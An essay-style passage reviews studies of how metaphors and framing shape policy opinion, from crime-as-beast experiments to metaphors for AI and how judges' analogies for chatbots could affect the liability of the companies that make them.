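The best-known evidence comes from the experiments in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), in which the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a report about crime in an invented city. Some read that crime was a beast, others that it was a virus. More than seven in ten of the first group suggested tougher enforcement, compared with a little over half of the second. The second group was more likely to suggest social reforms.

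Other researchers could not reproduce the effect. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014) describes four experiments that added a version of the report with no metaphor. The choice of metaphor made no difference, but simply reading about crime made people favour enforcement. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that people's understanding of one of the possible answers had changed since 2011. They also reanalysed the other team's data and found an effect after allowing for people's attitudes to crime. The effect is probably small, since it depends on such adjustments.

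Later work also found mixed results. *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* (2023) found that describing fraud as an enemy, a virus or an issue made no difference to support for policies. People who had experienced such fraud gave slightly higher priority to fighting it, whichever description they read. *Framing social policy preferences* reviews a wider range of experiments that varied how a policy was presented. About 30% found clear effects, 9% found none, and most of the rest were mixed. One of the largest effects came from new information, when 70% of people changed their initial opinion of a basic income after learning how it would affect their own household's income and the poverty rate.

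Surveys show that the comparisons people make for AI correlate with their attitudes toward it. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from more than 12,000 Americans over a year. The metaphors and the impressions they conveyed explained about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI. But people who already trust AI may choose friendlier metaphors, so this doesn't show that metaphors cause trust.

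Surveys can also frame safety and innovation as alternatives. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people chose between pairs of proposed regulations, each meant to strengthen either safety or innovation, but never both. However, if electronic signatures are a good precedent, a rule that makes people safer could also make them more willing to use AI.

Comparisons probably matter more in institutions than in opinion polls. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collects 55 ways of describing AI and considers which policies each brings to mind. He also describes how the American military treated the internet as a "space" in which to fight, like land, sea and air, and how this helped lead to a separate military command for it.

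Judges often have to choose a comparison when they apply old laws to new things. A 1996 American law protects websites from liability for what their users write. If a judge decides that a chatbot is like a search engine, its maker may get some of that protection, but if the judge decides it is more like an author, the maker may have to pay damages when the chatbot says something false and harmful about a person. The second ruling would give AI companies a much stronger reason to make their chatbots accurate, even if the comparison didn't change public opinion.
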